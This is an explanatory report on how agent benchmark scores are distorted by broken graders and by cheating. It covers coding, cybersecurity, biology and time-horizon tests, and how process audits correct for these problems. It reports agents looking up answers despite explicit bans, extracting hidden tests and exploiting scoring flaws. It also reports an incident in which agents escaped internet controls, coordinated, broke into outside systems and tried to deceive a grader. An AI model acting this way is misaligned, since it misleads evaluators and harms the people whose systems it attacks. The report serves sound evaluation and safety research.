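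Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed. The agent had therefore done a useful part of the work, even though its success rate was 38% by one measure and zero by the other.

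This study is too small to give a reliable rate, the two projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR had removed the runs in which the agent found the published solution on GitHub, so copying does not explain the gap.

Most of the faults these two studies found are not shortcuts. An agent that writes a correct repair in an untidy style has shown the ability SWE-bench was meant to test. The score is wrong only if someone reads it as the share of a programmer's work the agent can finish alone. A customer who expects to review the code anyway may care more about the 26 minutes than the zero.

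### Other agent benchmarks

The problems extend beyond SWE-bench. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers two conditions for a sound score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader accepts the result if and only if the agent has solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results, and eight did not disclose known weaknesses.

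The largest errors came from simple oversights. τ-bench tests whether an agent can serve customers, and 38% of its airline tasks contain a request that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. For these tasks, the grader checked only that the booking records had stayed the same, so a program that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a WebArena task in which the correct travel time was 63 minutes, but an AI judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes".

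KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it tested them on too narrow a range of inputs. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, scored one leading agent 28 points too low on its web-browser section because 13 of the section's 46 tasks were broken. These tasks used live websites that had since changed, and the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed.

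Errors of this size can change which agent appears better. When researchers added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, 24% of the agents on its leaderboard changed position.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent solely to exploit weaknesses in benchmark scoring. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored high on all eight benchmarks they tried, with perfect or nearly perfect scores on most, without solving a single task. This is evidence that the benchmarks could be cheated, but it does not show that any model on their leaderboards got its score that way.

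## Cybersecurity and biology tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and government institutes also test whether AI models could help people break into computer systems or build biological weapons. An inflated score on these tests makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In cybersecurity tests, however, the shortcut may itself be a break-in, which can be alarming even though the score is invalid.

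### What a flag proves

Many cybersecurity tests, like Cybench, consist of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent has to recover a secret string called the flag. Flags are very hard to guess, so a correct one is good evidence that the agent broke in, as long as there is no other way to get it.

Some posted solutions to Cybench tasks contain the flags, so an agent with internet access can copy a flag instead of solving the task. A test can prevent this by creating a new flag for every run. *CyberBinGym* (2026) does so, and it also restricts outside access and checks how the agent obtained the flag.

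A new flag would not be enough, because a posted solution also explains the method. In one Cybench run that Kouremetis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages on honest attempts. It then searched for the puzzle by name, learned the one trick it had missed from someone else's solution, and used it to break in.

An agent may also capture a flag by attacking a different weakness from the one in the task. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 898 tasks built from known vulnerabilities in real software. Each task includes an input that triggers the vulnerability, and the agent has to develop that input into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended vulnerability. GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 120 through the intended vulnerability.

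The right figure for GPT-5.5 depends on the question. The 120 suits a programmer who needs to know how serious one particular flaw is. The 210 is closer to the truth about how often GPT-5.5 can break into such software by any route, although a few of those attacks may have reused published methods. Wang and colleagues use the lower figure as their main score and treat the additional break-ins as evidence of ability in their own right.

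### How often agents looked up the answer

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode conducted the largest published audit of cheating on Cybench. Their July 2026 report covers 22 models from seven developers, which attempted 23 medium-difficulty puzzles, 13 of them about cryptography. Each agent had a command line, Python and web search, and could work for up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

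Every model attempted every puzzle three times, each time with a different set of instructions. The first set did not mention cheating. The standard set told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution. The severe set listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure for any of them, even if the flag was correct.

The researchers audited all 1,518 resulting transcripts. An AI judge read each one, and a program then searched for signs of cheating that the judge had missed. The judge reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled those still in dispute. The researchers left out the 23 runs of Grok 4.20 under the standard instruction because the model stopped without making a valid attempt.

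| Instruction about cheating | Attempts | Passes | Passes without cheating | Pass rate (P) | Share of passes with cheating (q) | Solve rate (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 210 | 132 | 41.5% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 483 | 204 | 174 | 42.2% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 506 | 185 | 174 | 36.6% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The figures in the first row agree with the formula for the solve rate:

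S = P(1 − q) = 0.415 × (1 − 0.371) = 0.261

The inflation ratio P/S is therefore about 1.6. Twenty-one of the 22 models cheated at least once when given no instruction against cheating. Across all attempts, failed or passed, agents tried to cheat 33.0% of the time without such an instruction, 18.6% with the standard one and 8.5% with the severe one. Stronger models did not cheat systematically more or less than weaker ones.

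Instructions did not stop every model. In seven runs under the severe warning, the model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it. For example, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a posted solution and noted that it should not read the solution. About 80 messages later, after its own attempts kept failing, it read the solution and captured the flag.

### How much ability the cheating hid

The ratio of 1.6 overstates the inflation, because models could have honestly solved some of the puzzles they cheated on. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case. Without an instruction, it passed 10 puzzles, only 2 of them honestly, which gives an inflation ratio of 5, the highest in the study. With the standard instruction, it passed 11 puzzles, 9 of them honestly. The instruction raised Claude Opus 4.8's honest passes from 8 to 20.

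Under the severe warning, the models together had 42 more honest passes than without an instruction. If each of these replaced one of the 78 passes that had involved cheating, r would be 42/78, or 0.54. But 15 of the 42 came from two cryptography puzzles on which agents had cheated in only four of 44 attempts. At least 11 of those 15 must have another cause, such as chance or some other effect of the warning, so 0.54 is probably too high.

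Results also varied widely between puzzles. Just over half of the 78 passes with cheating came from five puzzles that no model solved honestly without an instruction. One of these, a web-security puzzle, had six passes, all with cheating. Under the severe warning it again had six, but five were honest, so models evidently could solve it. Three cryptography puzzles had 20 passes between them without an instruction. Under the severe warning, no model solved any of the three honestly in 66 attempts, which suggests that their original scores almost entirely reflected access to the solutions.

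The way the researchers labelled passes also makes the solve rate uncertain. Their judge counted a search for a puzzle's solution as cheating even if the search returned nothing, so an agent that then solved the puzzle unaided lost credit for it. This is a reasonable way to measure how often models break rules, but it can overstate how many passes depended on a shortcut. The labels could also understate that number, since the puzzles date from 2022 to 2024 and a model that remembered a published solution would have appeared to solve the puzzle honestly.

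Readers often can't make such a correction from developers' own reports. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the documents that the seven developers publish about their models. Four of the developers test cybersecurity ability, and none of those four reported auditing the results for cheating. Anthropic reported a score near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. For its next model, Anthropic excluded runs with cheating from its software engineering scores but did not report doing the same for cybersecurity.

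### Why earlier audits found far less cheating

Two earlier audits of Cybench had found little cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported in 2025 that agents had passed by cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's logs. The Meerkat study, published by Stein, Brown and colleagues in April 2026, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

These percentages have different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, while the Meerkat study divided by passes only. The Dreadnode counts allow a comparison with each:

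| Audit | Passes with cheating | Share of passes | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 4 | Not reported | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | 16 | 3.4% | Not reported |
| Dreadnode, no instruction | 78 | 37.1% | 15.4% |
| Dreadnode, severe warning | 11 | 5.9% | 2.2% |

Changing the denominator lowers the Dreadnode figure from 37.1% to 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's. It doesn't explain any of the elevenfold difference from the Meerkat study, which used the same denominator. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that they also counted failed attempts to cheat, but this affects only their 33.0% figure, because the 37.1% includes no failures.

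The difference from CAISI's results is probably due in large part to the choice of models, since CAISI's logs came from older models. CAISI found successful lookups only for o3 and GPT-5, two of the most capable agents it had tested. DeepSeek R1-0528 is the only model in both audits, and neither found it cheating. This is only weak support for the explanation, because R1-0528 passed almost nothing in the Dreadnode study.

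The agents also had different tools. CAISI's agents had to write their own commands to fetch web pages, whereas Dreadnode's had a ready-made search tool. Without an instruction, 161 of the 167 attempts with cheating in the Dreadnode study involved the web, so easier access could make a large difference to how often agents cheat.

CAISI and the Meerkat study also used a stricter standard for what counted. CAISI used an AI reviewer to look for runs that an agent had solved with an online solution, and people confirmed each one. CAISI describes its figure as a lower bound because the reviewer may have missed cases. The Meerkat study likewise required more evidence than a suspicious search. Kouremetis and colleagues added the second check because they found that their own judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages.

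Differences in instructions may explain much of the remaining gap. With the severe warning, Dreadnode's share of passes that involved cheating fell to 5.9%, not far above the Meerkat figure. Some runs in the earlier audits may have included a similar warning by default. Nobody has applied all three detection methods to the same transcripts, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

CAISI found successful cheating in 4.8% of its logs for CVE-Bench, 16 times its rate for Cybench, so neither rate applies to cybersecurity tests in general. GPT-4o's server crash was one of the CVE-Bench cases. Several models had found the same loopholes in particular tasks.

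In its cybersecurity tests, Britain's AISI found rates of attempted cheating between those found by CAISI and Dreadnode. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs of each model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no case in which cheating inflated one. Frequent attempts to cheat therefore need not inflate scores if reviewers remove the successful ones.

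### Biology questions that give away the answer

In biology, the best-documented shortcuts are in multiple-choice questions. Researchers often use WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions testing knowledge that could be a step towards a biological weapon.

A test-taker can do better than random guessing on multiple-choice biology questions without knowing any biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the questions it used. Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" were also correct most of the time, and Google's small model Gemma 2B tended to choose them whatever the other options were.

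The same paper tested how much Gemma relied on such cues. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and Gemma answered 172 questions correctly in every order, which would normally suggest that it knew the answers. But when it was shown only the options, without the question, it still chose the right one in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172, or 23%. The number rose to 72 when the test required correct choices in at least 20 of the 24 orders.

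*Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a similar test to clean the whole set. Three models received only the answer options, and all three chose correctly on 405 questions, or 31.8%. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The researchers removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868.

Removing the 405 questions can change a model's score a lot. A model that could answer only those questions and guessed at the rest would score about 49% on the full set and 25% on the cleaned one. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models did substantially better on the removed questions than on the remaining ones. Part of that gap is to be expected, because questions that three models answer correctly are likely to be easier for other models too.

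*Deep Ignorance* tried to keep models ignorant of dangerous biology by filtering their training data, so a low score meant success. A model that gained points from the wording of the answer options would have made the filtering look less effective than it was.

Some of the 405 answers may not have been shortcuts. A model shown only the options Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice can guess that the question is about the capital of France and answer it from knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore has models both choose an option and guess the missing question. It treats a question as flawed only if the models choose correctly but their guess doesn't match the original.

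The cues can also explain only a little of a very high score, though they can greatly distort the score of a small model or one deliberately made to lack the tested knowledge. A model that scores 90% on the full set must get at least 85% of the cleaned questions right, even if it answered all 405 removed questions from cues.

Even a high score on the cleaned set shows only that a model knows facts. *ABC-Bench* (2026) instead gives agents biology tasks to carry out and compares them with human experts. The experts had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. The researchers also guarded against shortcuts by the humans. They checked screenshots and compared submissions with AI answers for signs of AI use.

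Tests of dangerous abilities can also produce scores that are too low, because models may refuse the task. *ABC-Bench* corrects its scores for refusals and marks a result as unreliable if the model refused at least half of its attempts. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 completed 120 ExploitGym tasks without OpenAI's default safety filters, but made no progress when Wang and colleagues turned them back on. The result with filters measures how well they worked on those requests, not what the model could do without them.

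### The Hugging Face incident

In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

A much more serious case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity test escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym without the full safeguards it applies to its public products.

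Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the vulnerability cannot be turned into an attack. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI also allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

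The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had found a general way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the grader to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores.

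In both accounts, the agents were trying to score well, but the accounts differ somewhat on the more specific motive. OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was the search for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The extent of the security breach was outside their remit (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), and they did not check OpenAI's report. Their work is therefore good evidence about the aims and cooperation of the agents they studied, but OpenAI's account remains the main source for how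 far the intrusion went.

A flag obtained this way is no evidence that the agent could exploit the vulnerability in its task, so an evaluator should not count it as a success. But the agents had found and combined previously unknown flaws in systems that real companies were using, which is at least as worrying as success on many of the tasks in the test. An evaluator who only deleted these runs would discard strong evidence of the models' hacking ability and so estimate it too low.

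Most shortcuts reveal much less. An agent that downloads a posted Cybench solution has shown that it can search the web, which isn't alarming. Evaluators therefore need to record both whether an agent took a shortcut and what the shortcut required, because developers need both facts to decide on safeguards.

The incident is weaker evidence about what one agent can do alone, because the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI also says the agents most involved used an extraordinary amount of computing for their reasoning. Nor does the incident show how the public products would behave. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

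## Time horizons and the treatment of cheating

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task, and a few passes on long tasks can multiply it, whereas every pass on the tests described so far adds the same amount to the score. In June 2026 METR measured a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

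A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the calculation starts with human times. METR hires skilled professionals to finish each task as quickly as possible, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. These people are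 new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the code might need much less.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite they analysed have no usable human completion time and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and each run either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to these results that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

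p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The number β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever the value of β.

METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a 95% interval, it repeats the whole calculation many times on random samples of the families, tasks and runs.

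The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How a few long tasks move the result

Suppose a small test has ten tasks that take an expert one hour, ten that take four hours and ten that take 16 hours. An agent attempts each once and passes eight, five and two of them. The curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 gives exactly these rates:

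1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8

1/(1 + 4/4) = 0.5

1/(1 + 16/4) = 0.2

The agent's time horizon is therefore four hours. If it passes more of the 16-hour tasks and does the same as before on the others, fitting the curve again gives these results:

| Passes on the ten 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 hours |
| 3 | 4.9 hours |
| 4 | 6.5 hours |
| 5 | 10.1 hours |

Three extra passes raise the ordinary pass rate from 50% to 60%, but they multiply the horizon by two and a half. Each pass lengthens the horizon more than the one before because it also flattens the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

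METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. In this example, the flatter curve lowers it from 60 minutes to 31, even though the agent did no worse on any task. One of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon study explains in a post for METR that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% figure.

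Suppose the three extra passes came from cheating. The horizon is 10.1 hours if they count as successes and 4.0 hours if they count as failures. If the evaluator drops those runs, the agent has two passes in seven attempts at the 16-hour tasks, and the horizon is 4.7 hours.

### The results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR looks for cheating in every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. Under the standard rule, a run with confirmed cheating counts as a failure even if the scoring program accepted the result.

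This rule had an unusually large effect on Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
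| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The interval for the middle estimate is so wide because dropping the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research work.

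### What each treatment assumes

The three treatments make different assumptions about how the model would have done without cheating. Like the solve rate, counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done any of the tasks it cheated on honestly, while counting it as success assumes that the model could have done all of them.

Cheating can be counted as failure because the agent did not do the task. When Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, it gave no evidence of whether it could have written the program. The resulting figure is the right one for measuring what the agent achieved within the rules.

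The same figure is normally a lower bound on ability, but two things can push it too high. Cheating that the reviewers miss still counts as success. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, so a rule that turns passes on those tasks into failures could raise a strong model's horizon. METR found that if it treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Sol's estimates depended heavily on long tasks, where extra failures lower the horizon, so 11.3 hours is still best understood as a low estimate.

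The rule also makes comparisons between models less fair. If two models have the same ability, the one that cheats more often gets the shorter horizon, so the gap between their horizons reflects a difference in conduct.

Counting the cheating runs as successes gives an upper bound on the time horizon, as far as cheating is concerned. The true figure could be higher only for other reasons, such as a faulty task that rejects correct work. But the resulting estimate of 270 hours is too unreliable to use as that bound, because no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. The estimate depends on extending the curve to tasks about nine times longer than any METR had tested. If Sol could have honestly solved every task it cheated on, the suite was too easy to measure its time horizon.

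Dropping the runs also assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded on them about as often as it did on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. In the invented example, that is about two times in seven.

The 71-hour estimate for Sol, which leaves out runs where the model cheated, could be too long or too short. Some agents cheat after honest attempts have failed, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it looked up a Cybench solution after more than 200 messages. Dropping such runs removes likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Other agents cheat because it is less work. The model in Cursor's audit could write its own repairs to replace about three-quarters of the ones it had copied, so dropping runs like those would remove likely successes and make the horizon too short. It is impossible to tell from the three estimates for Sol which kind of cheating was more common, so 71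 hours can't be treated as a bound or a best guess.

Repeated runs can help when an agent cheats in only some of its attempts at a task. If it cheats in four of six attempts and passes honestly in the other two, those two passes are direct evidence that it can do the task. Counting the four as failures would give it a success rate of only 33%, and dropping them would give a better estimate. But if the agent cheats in all six, dropping them leaves no attempts to estimate from, and the evaluator has to rerun the task with the loophole closed.

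### Other sources of error

Even without cheating, time horizons are imprecise. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the published intervals, which allow for it, often extend to half and double the estimate. METR has also measured how much other choices matter, and the treatment of Sol's cheating mattered far more than any of them:

| Change to the calculation | Models affected | Effect on the time horizon |
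|---|---|---|
| Count cheating as success instead of failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | More than 20 times longer |
| Drop runs with cheating instead of failing them | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 6 times longer |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% shorter |
| Allow for errors in human times | Claude Opus 4.6 | Roughly 25% to 40% shorter |
| Use another reasonable curve | Leading models in early 2026 | Up to 35% shorter |
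| Correct a mistake in the fitting, March 2026 | Leading models in early 2026 | Up to 20% shorter |

In March, METR corrected its calculation, which had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made every curve a little too flat, which lengthened the horizons of the strongest models.

A handful of public tasks can change a model's measured time horizon by hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

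METR thinks Opus 4.6's gain was concentrated on public tasks because they involve optimising something, which the model does especially well. This is plausible, since the model also did well on other tasks of this kind. Memorisation is another possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model remembered them. For other models, leaving out the public tasks usually changed the time horizon by no more than 10%.

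*How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of the 2025 results. The best models then had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. Since the topics of the tasks are public, a developer could easily inflate its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to. If the developer did this by training on similar problems, the model would break no rule during the test, so a search of its transcripts for cheating would find nothing.

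### Revising the suite

METR can also deal with cheating by changing the tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the original suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised another 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors.

METR's new task suite gave longer time horizons for recent models than the old one did. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. If loopholes had been the main problem with the old suite, the recent models' horizons would probably have fallen. METR made all the changes to the tasks at once, so these figures do not isolate the effect of removing the tasks that were easy to cheat on. Confusing instructions or faulty scoring in the old tasks may have held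 scores down, and the new tasks may have suited recent models better.

METR also moved to different software for running the tests, but this had a smaller effect. On the new suite, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

The revision raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, lowering the upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

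### Errors in the human times

Human times are uncertain even when measured. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates for tasks without a measured time fall within a factor of four. The longest times in noisy data are likely to be too high, so some tasks that METR lists at 16 hours probably take less, and a model that passes them gets too much credit. When METR capped every task at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

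Other corrections would lengthen the horizons. The human times exclude failed attempts, even though a professional giving up after eight hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR excluded these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

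Errors like these affect every model tested on the suite, so they distort comparisons between models less than they distort the individual figures. Cheating distorts comparisons more because some models cheat much more often than others.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 models and compared this with how long the task took people. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The suite had too few long tasks to make the same comparison reliably for much longer horizons.

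By May 2026 the leading models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Two of the three estimates for Sol are far above 16 hours. The third is 11.3 hours, but its interval extends to 40 hours.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal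 (2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

No task in the previous suite was as long as a working week, so METR needed the new tasks to support such a result. Dividing 40 hours by Sol's 11.3 hours would still be a poor measure of progress between the two models, because the tasks are different and Sol's figure depends heavily on the decision to count its cheating as failure.

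Human times are also harder to obtain for longer tasks, because each measurement requires paying an expert for a week or more. If estimates for week-long tasks are no more accurate than those in the old suite, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take from 10 to 160 hours.

The open-ended tasks address a different weakness. The earlier suite used tasks that a program could score, and developers can train models extensively on such tasks. The METR post argues that this makes it hard to design them without overestimating how well a model will do at real work. A time horizon measured on them could therefore be misleading even if the model never cheated.

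In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Having researchers score the work removes some of the opportunities that Sol exploited, because there are no hidden tests to extract. But evaluators can score fewer attempts this way, and researchers may disagree about what is useful. As long as every design fails, the test also cannot show whether one model is closer to succeeding than another.

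## How process audits work, what they correct and what they miss

METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol only because its staff had read the transcripts and marked the runs that involved cheating. This was a process audit, an examination of transcripts, tasks or graders to find out why runs passed or failed. Some of the largest published corrections from audits have raised scores, although audits have a reputation for lowering them.

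### From keyword search to rerun

Keyword search takes the least effort of any method. A program scans every transcript for text that honest work seldom produces, such as the path of a hidden test file. This works when the agent leaves an obvious trace. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that were supposed to research factual questions but found the benchmark's own dataset in a public repository. The agents noted that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and copied the answers. A search for the word "benchmark" would find those runs, along with many in which the agent did nothing wrong. A match shows only that the text occurred, so someone still has to check whether the agent used what it found. Finding no match proves little, because an agent that reproduces a memorised repair leaves no such trace.

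A program can also check whether the agent changed files it should have left alone. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily edit the tests or write the expected outputs into their code. It compared three detectors with human review: an alert for edited test files, a set of hidden tests and an AI judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. An alert for edited files cannot catch an agent that writes the expected outputs into its program.

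An AI judge can use context to distinguish an agent that read a project's history to understand a function from one that copied the fix from it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent judge. But judges can lose track of long transcripts, as Dreadnode's did in its Cybench audit.

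Human reviewers can settle cases the judge leaves in doubt, and their labels can be used to measure the judge's errors. AISI tested its AI monitor on cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much the monitor missed. That estimate can't cover kinds of cheating nobody has noticed. Human review is also slow, and a model's account of its own work can mislead reviewers.

These three methods can establish what an agent did, but it takes a rerun to find out what it would have done without the shortcut. In Cursor's audit, only the rerun showed that copying had added just 14 points to the model's score.

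Rerunning a test with shortcuts blocked gives the strongest evidence about ability, but it covers only the shortcuts that someone has found and blocked. According to Hamin and Edelman, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers and blocked their access to Hugging Face. That block would not stop an agent from finding a copy on another site or reproducing a memorized answer. Evaluators still need the weaker methods to find what to block.

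### Four principles for reading transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for turning transcripts into evidence. The first is to decide what the audit should establish: whether the score reflects ability, whether the ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. This determines how much proof the auditor needs. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, so the auditor can search broadly and discard false alarms by hand. Measuring how far cheating raised a score requires an accurate rate of cheating, so false alarms matter as much as misses.

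The second principle is to check that the record is complete. An auditor can't tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing all its instructions, which may be spread across the benchmark, the scaffold and the developer's own system prompt. The record should also include what the grader received and how it reached its decision. Even well-resourced auditors can lack material. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

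The third is to have people validate the judge's labels. The auditor starts with a general question, such as whether the agent cheated, and reads transcripts to turn it into a rubric with precise conditions. People then check a sample of flagged and unflagged runs, preferably runs not used to write the rubric, because a rubric adjusted to fit certain transcripts will look more accurate on those than on new ones. The auditor can use the results to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the shortcut share.

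The fourth is to measure how the labels relate to the results. If nearly all the cheating occurred in failed runs, it did little to inflate the score. The auditor can then calculate a risk ratio, which divides the success rate of runs with the behaviour by the success rate of runs without it. In the Cybench study by Kouremetis and colleagues, when the instructions did not mention cheating, agents passed 78 of the 167 attempts in which they cheated and 132 of the other 339:

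(78/167)/(132/339) = 0.467/0.389 = 1.2

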